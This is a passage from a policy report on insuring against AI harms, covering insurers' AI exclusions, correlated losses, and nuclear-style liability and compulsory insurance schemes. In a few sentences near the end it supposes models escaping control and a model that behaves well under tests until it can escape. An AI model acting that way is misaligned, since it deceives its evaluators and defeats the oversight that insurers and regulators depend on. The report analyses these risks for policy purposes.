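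Unions can support action on both job losses and extinction risk. SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047, a bill that included protections for whistleblowers, a traditional union concern. Safety laws for frontier developers also place no burden on most union members, but a halt to data-centre construction would take work from electricians and builders. In Just Capital's poll, executives said they would direct about 28% of any extra profit to shareholders and 17% to training workers, which may help explain why unions distrust promises that AI's gains will reach employees.

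### Which insurers want to exclude AI

Insurers have a more direct interest in AI's failures than most industries because they may have to pay for them. In November 2025, AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley were asking US regulators to let them exclude AI claims from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, citing the Financial Times. CSIS also names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, Tokio Marine and Fairfax. State commissioners approved more than 80% of such requests. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reported. A filing gives an insurer the option of excluding AI, and AIG said it had no plans to use its own.

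Older insurance policies rarely mention AI, so they often cover it by default. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* says insurers call this "silent AI" cover and are moving away from it. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to adopt standard wording that excludes injury, property damage and defamation caused by generative AI. A narrower version of the exclusion keeps cover for physical harm. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI.

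John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that broad AI exclusions in insurance policies could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in more of it, but buyers want it too. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, and more than 90% said they needed cover for AI threats.

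Insurers are reacting to ordinary lawsuits. These are hard to insure against partly because the cost of a false or misused output varies so much. Air Canada paid about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a discount, while a Minnesota solar company is claiming more than $110 million from Google over a false AI summary. Insurers also can't easily see how a customer uses AI, so they can't tell a careful hospital from a reckless one.

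When insurers exclude AI, the businesses that use it are left with much of the risk. OpenAI's standard business terms limit most of its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a clinic pays $200,000 a year for a model under such terms, and the model's mistake leads to a $5 million claim. If the clinic's insurer excludes AI, the clinic could recover at most $200,000 from the developer and would have to pay at least $4.8 million itself.

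Companies that use AI have a financial reason to want more liability for developers. A model bill that the Future of Life Institute (2026) published in July would make frontier developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would exempt businesses that use the models, and it would cancel contracts that make those businesses pay the developer's damages. Developers of open-weight models would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release.

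### Why insurers fear correlated losses

Insurance works because disasters usually happen to different customers at different times. AI may break this pattern, because thousands of companies rely on the same few models. According to *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from the failure of one model.

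Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The average loss is $100 million a year in both columns of the table, but in the second column all the companies use the same AI model, so any failure affects all of them at once.

| | Separate failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Loss in most years | Close to $100 million | None |
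| Loss the insurer must be ready for | About $130 million | $10 billion |
| Premium per company | About $13,000 | About $60,000 |

The last figure assumes that investors want an extra 5% a year for putting $10 billion at risk, which adds $500 million to the average loss. The companies would pay over four times as much for the same protection, and the insurer might still fail to raise the money.

Actual coverage limits are much lower than $10 billion. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. OpenAI had reportedly secured about $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025. George Lewin-Smith, who heads the AI insurer Testudo, said the billions of dollars in cover that large developers want isn't available anywhere.

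Insurance can't cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim or pay. Premiums therefore can't reflect that risk. If two AI models each had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in insured damage, and one also had a 1% chance of killing everyone, an insurer would charge both developers the same premium. Premiums also don't reflect losses far beyond what a company and its insurer own, and neither has a financial reason to reduce those losses.

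A proposal published in Noema would use punitive damages, which a court imposes on top of compensation, to address the risk of AI catastrophes too large to insure. If an AI system caused a small harm that could easily have become such a catastrophe, the developer would also pay for the risk it had taken. For example, if an escaped model did $1 million of damage and the court found that there had been a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the punitive damages would be $100 million. This would give developers a reason to prevent near misses, but the court would need a probability that experts can't agree on, and the first serious failure might be the catastrophe itself.

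### The nuclear model

Insurers faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover a major accident at a price the utilities could afford, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act requires every reactor operator to carry insurance. If an accident costs more than the operator's policy covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, and the federal government backs both layers. The Act also caps the industry's liability. Europe's Paris Convention similarly combines at least €700 million of private cover with €500 million from the state and €300 million from member states jointly, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

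*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civilian nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Bengio has urged governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as in the nuclear industry. The most detailed proposal of this kind, Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), covers events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. Developers would be strictly liable for these events. They would also be exclusively liable, so victims could sue only the developer, not the bank or hospital using its model. Developers' liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance.

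Trout gives several reasons to make insurance compulsory. A company that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one, and the developers that underestimate the danger most are likely to move fastest. A premium makes them pay for part of the risk every year, whatever they believe about the danger. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect developers. In the nuclear industry, insurers send engineers to check plants, and operators inspect one another through a joint body. Once, when a utility ignored warnings, that body took them to the utility's board and regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

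A July 2026 report by insurers, brokers and researchers, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, suggested about $500 million of private insurance per developer and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. If the fund held $20 billion and a failure cost $60 billion, the developer's insurer would pay $0.5 billion, the fund $20 billion and taxpayers up to $39.5 billion, depending on where Congress set the cap.

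Other proposals rely less on taxpayers. An article in Lawfare suggests making all frontier developers cover any damages that one of them can't pay, with the riskiest developers paying the most. This would give them a reason to watch one another. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* favours catastrophe bonds, whose investors receive regular payments from a developer but lose their money if a defined disaster happens.

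### Objections to the nuclear model

A nuclear accident happens at a known site under one regulator, but a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries and countries. CSIS concludes that an AI version of the Act would need a very different design. Even defining the event that triggers payment would be hard, and disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" could take years. The drug maker Merck fought its insurers until 2024 over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

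Critics can also call the cap a subsidy that makes developers less careful. Trout answers that bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so a cap set well above its wealth, with compulsory insurance, would make it pay more than it does now. That answer is weaker today than in 2024, when he doubted that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. Anthropic's market value passed $2 trillion when it went public in November 2026. A $200 billion cap might protect its shareholders from damages they could afford, although a catastrophe would also wipe out much of that value.

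Insurers may not be good regulators either. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) questions whether insurance can do much for AI safety. In their research on cyber insurance, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price, set shallow security requirements and paid ransoms that probably helped finance more attacks. Trout expects nuclear-style insurers to do better because they would pool their money instead of competing. But AI insurers already compete. Some require regular outside tests of the systems they cover, which cyber insurers rarely did, though it is too early to tell whether they will keep these requirements in a price war.

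Supporters of the nuclear model also want different things from it. Bengio wants insurers to force developers to be more careful, while CSIS wants a government backstop partly so that businesses will adopt AI faster. Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS paper, promotes the independent verification bodies that the paper recommends. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insurability are exaggerated and expect a market for AI cover to develop as the cyber insurance market did.

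Trout's plan might reduce existential risk where the same weakness could cause both a large accident and an existential catastrophe, though he does not claim that it covers extinction or that insurance can replace regulation. An insurer that refused to cover a developer until it fixed the faults behind the Hugging Face attack would make a more dangerous escape less likely. But insurers learn mainly from accidents and tests, so they would probably offer a low premium for a model that behaved well until it could escape.
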